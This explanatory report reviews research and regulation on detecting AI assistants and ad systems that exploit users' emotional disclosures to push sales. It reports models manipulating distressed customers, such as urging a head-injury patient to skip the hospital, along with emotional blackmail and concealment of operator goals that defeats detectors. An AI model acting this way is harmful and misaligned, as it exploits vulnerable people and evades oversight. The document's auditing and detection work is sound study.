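An outside auditor can run downloadable models and give them plain goals, but can't know what models or instructions a real company uses. The researchers therefore trained the detectors only on replies from downloadable models with plain goals, then tested them on new scenarios, all four kinds of goal, and commercial models. Half the test replies were positive cases, so guessing would score 50%. These are the accuracies of one detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, when it read both the customer's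 message and the reply.

| Task | Downloadable models | Unseen commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Screen for exploitative pushes | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| Separate exploitative pushes from ordinary ones | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Attribute a push to an operator's goal | 82.7% | 77.6% |

On the second task, DeBERTa averaged 79% across the five families of models when given the reply alone and 83% when also given the message. General-purpose language models given no training examples did much worse, at 62% or less. This is a little surprising because general-purpose models also produced the labels, but unlike the untrained judges, the labelling models knew the operator's goal and checked the reply sentence by sentence.

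The scores probably overstate the detectors' performance, because the test sets contained only replies that both labelling models had classified the same way, which removed many of the hardest cases. But the detectors relied on more than stock phrases. When another model paraphrased the replies to remove giveaways such as "since you" and "given your", the detectors lost only about three points of AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

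Recognising an exploitative sales push can require the customer's message as well as the assistant's reply. "You can always rely on us" puts pressure on someone who has nobody to talk to, but it is only a pleasantry to someone with a large family. To test this, Jiang and colleagues replaced each customer's disclosure with its opposite, left the reply unchanged and had the two models label it again. In the pairs where the label changed, a detector given only the reply could do no better than chance. A detector trained on such pairs reached 96.1% accuracy when given both sides. Many of the swapped conversations sounded unnatural, but accuracy was still 93.7% on the natural ones. An auditor who collects transcripts should therefore keep the customer's messages, even though these are more sensitive than the replies.

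Unfamiliar disclosures hurt detection more than unfamiliar models did. A detector trained on three kinds of disclosure and tested on the fourth had an AUROC of 73%, compared with 84% for one trained on the same number of replies covering all four. New phrasings of a familiar disclosure lowered AUROC by about six points. None of the four disclosures mentioned a death, so nobody knows how well these detectors would work for a grieving woman arranging a funeral. An auditor would need to train them on conversations about bereavement first, and a few hundred examples probably wouldn't be enough, since AUROC on the second task fell to between 60% and 66% with 824 training replies.

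### Sympathy and pressure use the same words

The detectors were worst at catching exploitative pushes aimed at vulnerable customers, where detection matters most. In replies from downloadable models, DeBERTa missed between 15.0% and 28.6% of these pushes, depending on the disclosure, compared with between 8.1% and 15.8% for the matched controls.

Exploitation is harder to detect when the customer is distressed, probably because a kind reply also mentions the distress. The reply about the head injury began by saying that it was understandable to feel anxious after such a blow. It then advised the customer to stay at home "since you're feeling so overwhelmed right now". Both sentences mention the customer's feelings in a gentle tone, but the second uses them as a reason to skip the hospital, and a detector has to learn that difference from examples. Exploitation is easier to detect when the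 customer is calm, because a reply seldom mentions a calm customer's state of mind unless the assistant is using it to argue for something.

Uneven errors can also distort a comparison between groups. Suppose that 20% of pushes to customers short of money are exploitative, compared with 10% of pushes to financially comfortable customers. The detector missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes in the first group and 10.4% in the second. Ignoring false alarms, it would flag 14.3% and 9.0% of pushes, shrinking a true gap of 10 points to about 5. Jiang and colleagues suggest either lowering the threshold for flagging replies to people who disclose distress or money worries, or having a person read those replies. A lower threshold would catch more exploitative pushes but also flag more replies that are merely sympathetic.

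### Did the operator ask for it?

An exploitative push isn't proof that the operator wanted it. The downloadable models pushed the less suitable option in 13.9% of replies even when they were given no goal. To hold an operator responsible for its instructions, a regulator has to distinguish those pushes from ones the operator asked for.

This worked well for plain goals, with an AUROC of about 94% for both downloadable and commercial models. When the system prompt told the assistant to hide its goal, the figure fell to 61% for downloadable models and 53% for commercial ones, barely better than guessing. The two human annotators did little better, correctly classifying 56% and 66% of 50 such pushes. The exploitation was still detectable, with an AUROC of about 90%. A company can therefore hide its own role much more easily than its assistant's exploitation of the customer.

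Detection also depends on how the assistant hides the push. Detectors trained on plain goals could still attribute a push when the assistant wrote like a caring friend (88%), but not when it gave only plain facts (48%). A few well-chosen facts can steer someone without any sales language, and an assistant with no goal writes in much the same way.

Training on hidden goals closed much of the gap. A detector trained on all four kinds of goal reached 84% on hidden goals in commercial models, up from 53%. The training mixture had to include some form of concealment, since performance on hidden goals stayed near 60% when it contained the policy and points prompts but no hidden goals. Auditors can write their own concealment instructions, but companies can invent new ones, so a detector will always be somewhat out of date. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that platforms require operators to register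 their commercial goals, which could then be looked up instead of guessed.

Some replies revealed the operator's influence so plainly that an auditor would have little need for a statistical detector. When the system prompt described the goal as company policy, between 11% and 29% of the Gemini models' replies to customers mentioned the policy or the approval of management or lawyers. In one reply, the model reassured a patient that the medical and legal teams fully backed spinal surgery without a second opinion.

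### When exploitative pushes are rare

Even if a detector is right 83% of the time in tests, most of its warnings may be wrong in real use. Half of the replies in the tests above were positive cases. Exploitative pushes are probably much rarer in real use, so even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than true ones.

Take a hypothetical detector that catches 83% of exploitative pushes (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 83% of other replies (its specificity). The chance that a flagged reply really is exploitative follows from Bayes' rule:

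precision = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of all replies that are exploitative. For 10,000 replies, the results are as follows.

| Prevalence | Exploitative replies flagged | Other replies flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,150 | 850 | 83% |
| 9.1% | 755 | 1,545 | 33% |
| 1% | 83 | 1,683 | 5% |
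| 0.1% | 8 | 1,698 | 0.5% |

At a prevalence of 1%, an investigator would have to read 1,766 flagged replies to find 83 real cases, which would take about 29 hours at a minute per reply. That is practical for a regulator with one company's transcripts, but unworkable for a live alarm on an assistant with a billion users. The detector would have to clear about 99.2% of harmless replies for half of its flags to be right at that prevalence.

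Jiang and colleagues found exploitative pushes in 9.1% of the downloadable models' replies when they combined the replies given with no goal and with a plain goal. This isn't an estimate for real websites, because nobody knows how many operators set such goals. Their best screening detector did better on those replies than the hypothetical detector because they had tuned its threshold for the task. It caught 67% of the exploitative pushes, and about 65% of its flags were right. If exploitative pushes made up 1% of replies and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about 16% of its flags would be right.

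Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, reached a similar conclusion about ten kinds of hidden influence in chatbot replies. They built examples whose correct labels they knew and asked language models to judge them. When given a description of what to look for, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed only 6% of cases of emotional manipulation and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless replies. If 1% of replies were manipulative, only about one flag in nine would be correct at those error rates. GPT-5.4 missed 51% of commercial manipulation cases, in which the chatbot always promoted Mercedes cars or Lenovo laptops. In a single reply, praise for a real and decent product is hard to tell from honest advice, though it would stand out if every customer received the same recommendation.

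Srivastav and colleagues also trained simpler classifiers, which tended to learn the subject rather than the manipulation. These classifiers flagged harmless answers that resembled manipulative ones in vocabulary or style, and they often failed when the same kind of manipulation moved to a new subject, such as from guilt about food to guilt about work. In an audit of assistants, the equivalent mistake would be to flag every warm reply to a sad person.

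Auditors can avoid part of the problem by measuring rates instead of accusing individual replies. If they know the detector's error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If the hypothetical detector flags 17.66% of replies, the corrected estimate is (17.66 − 17) ÷ (83 − 17), or 1%. But the correction is unreliable when the behaviour is rare. If the false-alarm rate were really 18% and the auditor assumed 17%, the same calculation would give 2.5% when the true rate was 1%. Comparing matched groups is safer, since false alarms that are equally common in both groups cancel out. Complaint transcripts don't come in matched groups, so this works only for conversations an auditor has designed.

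### Hidden ads are easier to find

Software is much better at finding an advertisement inserted into an answer than at judging whether a sales push exploits someone. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of 44,727 answers from AI search tools such as Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Language models had written ads into 13,996 of them. The researchers trained seven detectors on these answers, then had models write new ads in styles the detectors hadn't seen. The new ads were overt or covert, and appealed to emotion or reason.

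The best detector, which marks the exact words that belong to an ad, found 99.8% of the ads in the original test set and about 99% of the covert ads written by newer models. Smaller detectors missed more ads. An ad blocker would ideally run on the user's own device, but a detector that could run on an ordinary phone or laptop found 91% of the original ads and only 43% of the new covert ones.

The best detector raised about ten false alarms among 4,316 answers without ads. At that rate, about 80% of its flags would be right even if only 1% of answers contained an ad. However, the researchers used the same ad-free answers in every test, so they didn't check the false-alarm rate on other kinds of text, such as a conversation about grief in which the assistant recommends a charity by name.

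Covert ads were harder to detect than overt ones in 26 of 28 comparisons, and emotional ads were easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28. The second result may not hold for distressed users, because emotional language stands out in a factual answer about flights but much less when the user is already upset and the assistant is consoling them. The detector also can't determine whether anyone paid for the recommendation or whether the user's emotions influenced it.

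The two methods could work together. An ad detector could find the replies that promote something, and a second detector could check whether each promotion uses what the user disclosed. The second detector would still have to deal with sympathetic language, but its precision would be higher because exploitative pushes would be more common among the replies it checked. Nobody has yet tested this combination.

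### From test questions to live conversations

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known benchmark of manipulative chatbot behaviour, provides little evidence about selling to distressed people. It tested 14 models with 660 prompts for six kinds of dark pattern, including flattery, attempts to keep the user talking and bias towards the developer's own brand. On average, 48% of the replies contained a dark pattern. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke such behaviour, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use, and most of the models are now at least two years old.

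Brand bias is the category closest to advertising. It appeared in 29% of replies on average, from 1% for the small Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. But it measured whether a model favoured the company that made it, not whether it obeyed an operator who was selling something. Kran and colleagues could not test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots. They also note that they based their categories on the incentives of subscription businesses, and that models built for other purposes may show different patterns.

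*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) later tested five of these categories in live conversation. A language model read each turn of a chat and made a cartoon dog bark when it detected a dark pattern. The model's output matched the script on 92% of turns when the researchers selected it, but on only about 80% in the study itself, and most of its errors were false alarms. Participants who saw the warnings received about 13 each, roughly four of them on turns that the researchers had meant to be harmless. More than a third of all turns contained a planned dark pattern, so a much larger share of the warnings would be false in everyday chats, where dark patterns would be less common.

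Even so, the tool reduced how often people followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations, from 71.7% of the time without warnings to 53.7% with warnings they could dismiss. Of the 150 participants, 80% never flagged a manipulative message themselves. A detector may therefore be good enough to make customers pause even if it is too unreliable to support a legal case.

Each conversation that Jiang and colleagues tested consisted of one message in English and one reply, with an invented company and two options. A real sales agent might console the customer in its second message, ask about the family in its fourth and mention a loan in its ninth. The disclosure and the push might then never appear in the same exchange, and a detector that reads one exchange at a time could miss the connection. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) offers more realistic test material because its 1,035 participants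 discussed practical questions with models, some of which had a hidden and harmful incentive.

In the GAP experiments, the operator's goal also always conflicted with the model's own recommendation. In practice, a company will often want to sell what the model would have suggested anyway, and a sales pitch can frighten a customer into buying even a sensible product. The experiments did not cover ads chosen by auction either. If an ad system shows a loan offer because a user sounds desperate, the ad may be worded exactly as it would be for a calm customer, in which case even a perfect reader of the transcript would find no exploitative sentence to flag.

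## What evidence can only companies, regulators or real users supply?

An audit with simulated accounts might find that loan ads become more common after users say they feel low. But the ad system may not treat week-old test accounts the same way as people who have confided in the assistant for years. The auditor also can't see whether the software calculated anything about the user's mood, or whether anyone at the company wanted the result. And because simulated users never take out loans, the audit can't show that the ads harmed anybody.

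Transcripts aren't enough to settle these questions either, because detectors often fail to trace a sales push to an operator that has hidden its goal. The missing evidence has to come from the assistant's real users, the company's records, or regulators who can demand those records.

### Donated ads and conversations

In data donation, people volunteer records of what a service showed them, usually through a browser extension. For the Australian Ad Observatory, a university project that began in 2021, about 1,900 Facebook users installed an extension that copied the sponsored posts they saw and sent them to researchers, along with basic facts such as the person's age and gender. The project gathered more than 300,000 different ads. The extension ran only on computers, so it missed the ads people saw on their phones.

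To collect people's ChatGPT ad histories, the research company Measure Protocol asks them to install a Chrome extension, log into ChatGPT and press a button. Academic tools can struggle to find volunteers. The Chrome Web Store lists 16 users for the *Chatbot Data Donation Tool*, which has a Stanford contact address. Researchers could also apply to the National Internet Observatory, an American panel that covers phones and tablets as well as computers, according to *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025).

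An ad history without the conversations would show which ads a person saw but not what they had just disclosed. If users donated their conversations too, the panel could be large enough to be useful. For example, if 2,000 people each donated 20 conversations about shopping, and 3% of the conversations mentioned distress, researchers would have 1,200 to study. Donated data can show that distressed people see more loan ads, but it would be hard to tell whether distress is the reason, because distress isn't randomly assigned and people who mention it may also be poorer or need different things.

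Donors are more useful for checking whether simulated accounts are realistic. Researchers could have donors and test accounts send the same neutral questions about loans at the same time. If ads appeared on 26% of the donors' questions and 5% of the test accounts', researchers could learn little about real users from simulated audits. *The DSA's Blind Spot* gives reasons to expect some difference, since its TikTok accounts were new and each had a single interest, while real teenagers have several.

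Only real people can report what they bought, what it cost and whether they regretted it. They can also suggest harms that researchers might not think to look for. In the workshop run by Pranav and colleagues, participants worried that an ad-funded chatbot could show queer users ads for conversion therapy. The participants were discussing an imagined product, so their concern is a hypothesis to test.

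Users can also download the data a company holds about them, and in Europe the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (2026) examined such files from Facebook and X. X's contained several lists of advertisers, including one named "doNotReachAdvertisers". If an assistant's file contained a label such as "financially stressed", it would be direct evidence that the system had inferred a vulnerability. A file without such a label would prove little, because software can calculate a score, use it in an auction and discard it within a second.

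### A public archive of ads

The European Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's list of very large search engines on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

One of these duties, in Article 39, is to publish an archive of ads. For each ad, the archive must show the content, who paid, when it ran, the targeting parameters and how many people it reached, according to TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*. Each entry must stay up for a year after the ad last runs. The text of Article 39, in Prighter's *Additional online advertising transparency*, also requires both a search tool that accepts several criteria at once and a connection for researchers' software.

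An auditor could search the archive for lenders that describe their customers as desperate or overwhelmed. If OpenAI counts context hints as targeting parameters, anyone could see a hint such as "for when the bills are piling up". But the archive wouldn't reveal a pattern the conversion model learned by itself, because no advertiser would have requested it. It also wouldn't connect an ad to the conversation where it appeared.

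Researchers would need to check that the archive is complete by promptly looking up ads they had already recorded. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts had seen on TikTok and Instagram with what the official research tools returned. The researchers queried those tools months later, so some of the missing material may have disappeared in the meantime. Regulators can punish a poor archive. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failings in its ad archive.

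It isn't settled how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only some of its users, and that the chat function doesn't always search the web. They expect that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in both the archive and its risk assessment. OpenAI could still argue that an ad below a conversation that involved no search falls outside the rules. As long as OpenAI offers no personalised ads in the EEA, a European archive can't show how memories of past chats affect ads elsewhere.

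### Access for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request data that a designated service doesn't publish. The research must concern a systemic risk. The law's list of such risks includes harm to consumer protection and mental well-being, so a study of emotionally targeted selling should qualify. A separate rule gives a wider group of researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data that is public on the service.

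The route to non-public data opened in late October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026, but none had obtained data. Regulators had still approved no requests by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

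DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and waited about 80 working days for a reply. The application failed on five of seven points, including proof that the researchers were independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. Two members of the team had taken part in an earlier pilot of the process, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the result.

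Applicants also have to ask for data without knowing what the company holds. Bruns reports that the catalogues meant to tell them this remain superficial. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies benefit from the law's failure to define "data", because it lets them offer only predefined, aggregated sets. Totals by country and month would be useless for studying an ad that appeared thirty seconds after a user's disclosure.

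There is a precedent for requesting data about an AI product. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* announced one of the first requests, which asked Google how many people still visit websites after seeing an AI-written summary. Britain has no equivalent system working yet, and a taskforce there concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

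### What the official auditors checked

The DSA also requires designated services to pay for an independent audit every year. These auditors can enter the company and inspect its systems, which an outsider can't do. But the first audits used methods that would probably miss emotional targeting.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors tested whether YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok complied with the ban on ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health data. It covers four audit reports published in late 2024.

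| Service | What the auditors relied on | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The menu of targeting options offered advertisers no sensitive categories | Software that finds the same people through permitted options |
| Facebook and Instagram | Contracts made the data controller responsible for the data used in a campaign | Anything Meta's own system infers |
| TikTok | A filter blocked ads that contained forbidden keywords | An ordinary ad delivered to vulnerable people |

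A lender could choose "all adults" from the menu and write an ad that mentions only an interest rate. If the delivery software then learned to show the ad to people who had just lost a job, the ad would still pass all three checks.

Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods designed for financial reporting, in which an auditor confirms that a control exists and works on the day of the inspection. An ad system that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. The company's own explanations are also unreliable evidence. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor of ChatGPT should be equally careful with its "About this ad" option.

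The more confident auditors also gave more favourable conclusions. TikTok's auditors admitted that they lacked some evidence and gave negative conclusions. YouTube's auditors gave positive conclusions after reporting a successful validation, although they did not publish its accuracy. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may describe more rigorous tests. They recommend that official auditors simulate users and record what happens.

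Auditors sometimes reject a company's account. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe how Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running in the 2026 round of reports. They also found that Google had added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks. But they caution that these documents don't establish whether users are safe.

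### Logs and holdout experiments

A company's logs could show directly whether its ad system responds to distress. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) suggests what those logs might contain. It describes an advertising agent for chatbots that uses one model to decide whether a conversation should trigger an ad and another to judge whether each candidate ad is relevant. The researchers trained the relevance model on examples that people had labelled according to a written guideline. An auditor should request any such guideline, because it may include instructions for handling sad conversations.

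For a random sample of conversations, an auditor should also request these fields:

| Field | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity score for each message, and the cut-off for removing ads | Whether the filter noticed the disclosure, and how close it came to acting |
| Every ad in the auction, with its bid, relevance score and predicted chance of a sale | Which of these numbers changed after the disclosure |
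| The ad shown and its wording, or the reason for showing none | Whether the user saw a different message |
| Clicks, purchases, refunds and complaints | Whether distressed people bought more and regretted it |
| Software version, experiment group and personalisation setting | Whether a change to the product explains the pattern |

The company could run each conversation through the ad system twice, once as written and once without the user's emotional disclosure, without showing anyone the resulting ads. Suppose the disclosure raises the predicted chance of a sale from 5% to 6%. For an advertiser that would pay $40 per sale, the natural bid rises from $2.00 to $2.40. That change would prove that the system had used the disclosure, even if no field in the logs was called "mood".

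The auditor has to trust that the logs are genuine, but simulated accounts can help check this. The auditor already knows which ads those accounts saw, so missing or altered entries would be easy to notice.

Logs can't show what people would have bought if the system had ignored their feelings. To find out, the company could run a holdout experiment, in which it deletes emotional remarks from the text that the ad system reads for a randomly chosen half of users. The assistant and the safety filter would still read everything, so nobody would lose any protection. Because users were assigned at random, a reliable difference in purchases between the two groups would come from the ad system's use of those remarks.

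Suppose 2.5% of distressed users take out a loan when the ad system reads their remarks, and 2% do when it doesn't. By the formula used earlier for ad rates, the company would need about 13,800 distressed users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is a large sample for a university study but a very small one for ChatGPT. Showing financial harm would take longer, because someone would have to check months later which borrowers had fallen behind on payments, and lenders hold that information.

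OpenAI told AdExchanger that some eligible users saw no ads at first, so it may already have a rough comparison group. If OpenAI chose those users at random, it could compare distressed users who saw ads with distressed users who didn't. That would measure the effect of having ads at all, which is broader than the effect of timing them to a user's mood.

In company experiments, the company decides who may take part and what they may see, a weakness that a larger sample cannot fix. During the 2020 American election, Meta let university researchers study the effects of changing consenting users' feeds. The project's independent observer called this arrangement "independence by permission".

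Evidence of intent would most likely come from internal documents, like those in the FTC's cases. A company is unlikely to volunteer them, but regulators can compel some of this evidence. The European Commission can inspect a designated service and demand explanations of its algorithms. According to *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the joint board of Europe's data protection authorities, a service that identifies a systemic risk will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. That assessment should describe how the service uses sensitive information, so it would be a sensible first document to request.

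### A register of commercial goals

A business that deploys an assistant on its own website may state its commercial goal in a single sentence of the system prompt. An entry in the register that Jiang and colleagues propose could list the product the assistant should favour, who pays for this, the dates, and any instructions about vulnerable customers.

With a register, investigators could also run a better test by giving the same model the registered goal, then no goal, and comparing its replies to the same distressed customer. *CogManip* (2026) suggests that the goal can matter a great deal. It found that two models fostered dependency and used emotional blackmail more when their prompts contained a harmful goal, and less when they were given benign guidance. The paper recommends auditing system prompts and hidden goals.

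One weakness is that operators could register something bland, such as "help customers find the right plan". A platform that hosts the assistant can compare the entry with the system prompt. But Jiang and colleagues note that chatbots supplied by outside companies already run on more than 10,000 websites, and some operators may run a model on their own computers, where no platform can check. A company could also train a model to sell, so that the prompt would contain no sales instructions.

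Someone would have to check whether the register of sales goals was useful. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) turned an earlier proposal for a German AI register into a checklist of goals and applied it to two existing platforms. A similar checklist for the sales register could start with whether an outsider can find the goal of a particular assistant on a particular day.

### Legal risks for auditors

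Companies often forbid fake accounts and automated data collection in their terms of service, so auditors risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had been using a tool to collect political ads from volunteers. Facebook said that the tool breached its terms and violated the privacy of people who had not volunteered.

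Researchers in the United States are less likely to face criminal charges for breaking a website's terms than they once were. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access to computers, and researchers feared that breaking a site's terms might count. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that it doesn't, in a case brought by researchers who wanted to use fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, and the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research. But an advertising audit may not count as security research, and a prosecution policy is easier to reverse than a law.

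Fraud law is less settled. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* argues that using false names, phone numbers and personal stories could raise questions under the federal wire fraud law, and that the usual defences under the CFAA don't cover this. A fraud case against an auditor who invents a car repair should be weak, because the auditor wants information, not money. The risk grows if the auditor submits false loan applications or uses forged identity documents, neither of which an audit needs.

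At $3 a click, 1,000 clicks by simulated users would cost advertisers $3,000 and train the ad system on customers who don't exist. Auditors should instead record the ad and visit the lender's public website separately.

### Feigned sadness and real secrets

An auditor who pretends to be sad when talking to an AI assistant can still affect people. For example, a message that simulates a suicidal crisis might reach a human reviewer. Auditors can usually avoid this by using everyday distress and leaving crisis tests to the company or a specialist team. As Sabri and colleagues note, many audits with simulated accounts don't count as research on human subjects, so auditors may have to ask for an ethics review themselves.

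Donated conversations carry a larger risk, because they may describe an illness, a debt or another person's affairs. Notebookcheck reported that in June 2026 security researchers found two ad-blocking extensions had secretly recorded the AI chats of about 90,000 users. Replacing names with codes isn't enough to protect donors. Briefly's *Chatbot data harvesting yields sensitive personal info* describes a commercial database that hid panel members' identities but kept their messages word for word, including birth dates and medical record numbers.

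A browser extension could limit what researchers collect by looking for disclosures on the data donor's own computer and sending only a category, the time and the ad. The researchers couldn't recheck the category, so they might ask some donors for permission to read a few full conversations.

Consent is also complicated. Northeastern University's *Join the study*, a project that pays participants $10 to use a browser extension, says it will reveal its full purpose only at the end. Withholding it helps keep people's behaviour natural, but someone about to share a conversation about a bereavement has a strong claim to know why researchers want it.

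### The companies' case for keeping records closed

Privacy is the best argument against giving outsiders these records. OpenAI (2026) promises that conversations stay private, and many users would object to a stranger reading what they wrote after a funeral. Bruns reports that platforms argued during the debate over Article 40 that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly, but points out that the same platforms regularly sell these data. That criticism applies less to OpenAI, which doesn't show advertisers individual conversations.

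Auditors seldom need to read users' conversations. They could send their analysis to the company, which would run it on its own computers under supervision and return only totals. When researchers need individual records, Article 40 already requires a data management plan and recognised security standards. The failed TikTok application suggests that regulators take these conditions seriously.

Companies can also object that their auction formulas and prediction models are trade secrets. The DSA lets a service ask the regulator to change a request that would expose confidential information, but the service must suggest another way to provide the data. Running conversations with and without a user's emotional disclosure would often be enough, since comparing the bids shows how much the disclosure changes them without exposing how the model calculates them.

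The third objection is that advertisers would exploit what they learned. If OpenAI published the exact score at which it removes ads, a lender could test its hints until its ads reached people just below that score. That is a good reason to show the cut-off only to regulators and vetted researchers. The objection is weaker when applied to the result of a holdout experiment, because knowing that sad users saw 20% more loan ads wouldn't tell a lender how to get past the filter.
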